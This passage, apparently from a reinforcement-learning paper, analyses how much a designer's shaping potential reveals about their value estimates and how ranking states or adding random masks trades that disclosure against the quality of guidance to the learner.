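A designer who wants to use their own estimates can remove the parts that the learner does not need. For example, they can rank the states and space the potentials evenly. Both V* and the mistaken potential of 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 rank the corridor's states from 1 to 4, so both turn into 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Moving right still has the highest immediate reward in every state:

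| State | Potential | Reward for left | Reward for stay | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.275 | −0.05 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.3 | −0.075 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.325 | −0.1 | 0 |

An observer who recovers these potentials cannot tell whether the designer undervalued state 2. There are 24 ways to rank four states, so the ranking can disclose at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

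Ranking states by value is not always enough to guide the learner when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe move leads to a state worth 0.5, while a risky move leads to a state worth 0.6 with probability 60% and otherwise to a worthless one. The risky move is worth only 0.36 on average. But if the three states are given potentials of 1, 2 and 3 in order of value, the risky move has an average potential of 2.2, compared with 2 for the safe move, so the potentials favor the worse move. In such tasks, the designer has to disclose something about the size of the differences between state values.

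### Masking the potential with random numbers

The designer can also add a random number Ψ(s), the mask, to the potential of each non-terminal state, so that the learner trains with Φ + Ψ. Because this sum is also a potential, the optimal policies do not change, however large the mask is.

We can calculate how much the masked potential discloses. Suppose that, before seeing any rewards, an observer's uncertainty about each Φ(s) follows a Gaussian distribution with variance σΦ². The masks are Gaussian with mean zero and variance σΨ², and all these numbers are independent of each other. Assume the worst case, in which the observer recovers Φ + Ψ exactly from the rewards. The disclosure is the mutual information between Φ(s) and the sum, which measures how much seeing the sum reduces uncertainty about Φ(s). It equals the entropy of the sum minus the entropy of the mask:

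½ log₂[2πe(σΦ² + σΨ²)] − ½ log₂[2πeσΨ²] = ½ log₂(1 + σΦ²/σΨ²) bits per state.

The mask also makes the guidance worse. Since it has mean zero and is independent of everything else, it increases the expected squared error of the potential as an estimate of V* by σΨ². The last column of the next table shows the probability that two randomly chosen states keep the designer's order, ½ + arctan(σΦ/σΨ)/π.

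| Mask's standard deviation | Disclosure per state | Observer's remaining variance | Added squared error | Pairs still in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of σΦ | 1.66 bits | 10% | 0.11σΦ² | 90% |
| Equal to σΦ | 0.5 bits | 50% | σΦ² | 75% |
| Three times σΦ | 0.08 bits | 90% | 9σΦ² | 60% |

The door-opening experiment described earlier found gains with labels that were about 60% accurate, but this doesn't show that the largest mask in the table leaves useful guidance. That system could average out errors over many labelled pairs, while a mask gives the learner the same wrong number each time it visits a state.

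Independent masks are also worse for real potentials than you would expect from the table, because neighbouring states usually have similar values. On a path of 100 states with evenly rising potentials, neighbours differ by only about 3.5% of the potentials' standard deviation. A mask with the same standard deviation as the potentials would leave two neighbours in the right order only 51% of the time. This matters because a learner that moves one state at a time mostly compares neighbours.

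However, the observer can learn more when states have similar potentials. If the observer knows that 100 states share the same unknown potential, they can average out the masks. If the potential and each mask have equal variance, the observer learns ½ log₂(1 + 100), or about 3.3 bits, about the shared potential, compared with 0.5 bits from a single state. The designer would then lose much of the local guidance while hiding little of the overall pattern.

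Drawing a new mask for each learner weakens the protection in the same way. If the designer trains nine learners with the same Φ and independent masks three times as large, an observer who sees all nine masked potentials can average them and learn 0.5 bits per state. The designer should therefore use the same mask for every learner.

A mask that adds the same random number to the potential of every non-terminal state avoids damaging local guidance. It hides the level of the potentials but leaves the differences between them visible. It also makes the learner more optimistic or pessimistic by a random amount and, with a time limit, can slightly affect the comparison between policies.

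If the mask is much larger than the designer's estimates, the learner effectively trains with a random potential. Devlin and Kudenko, who proved that potentials may change over time, mostly studied randomly generated ones. Adamczyk and colleagues note that this work did not show improved performance. That result is expected for potentials unrelated to V*, given the argument at the start of this section.

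### What the rest of the task discloses

Even when the potential is hidden, the task reward reveals some of what the designer knows or wants, because it specifies what the learner should achieve. In the MiniGrid tasks, for example, the reward for reaching the goal falls by about 0.003 per step, which shows how the designers trade speed against success. A learner that receives the task reward separately can observe this trade-off whatever potential the designer chooses.

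Episode rules can also reveal the designer's aims. In the robot tasks with the vision-language model, episodes continue for a fixed number of steps after the robot succeeds, and the robot earns 1 for each step the object remains in place. The designers chose this rule so that the robot would learn to hold the goal position. A learner could infer that aim from the rule and the task reward, without any shaping.

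The state description reflects what the designer considers relevant. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reward code had access to the agent's position, the object it was carrying and short texts describing events. Removing the texts made no difference in DoorKey-8×8. In KeyCorridor, a harder task with a key, the success rate was 86.8% without them and 55.2% with them, in five runs each. The language model wrote new reward code for each condition, so chance differences between the programs may explain much of this gap. Still, the results don't suggest that the event descriptions were necessary, and a designer could apparently have withheld them without lowering the success rate.
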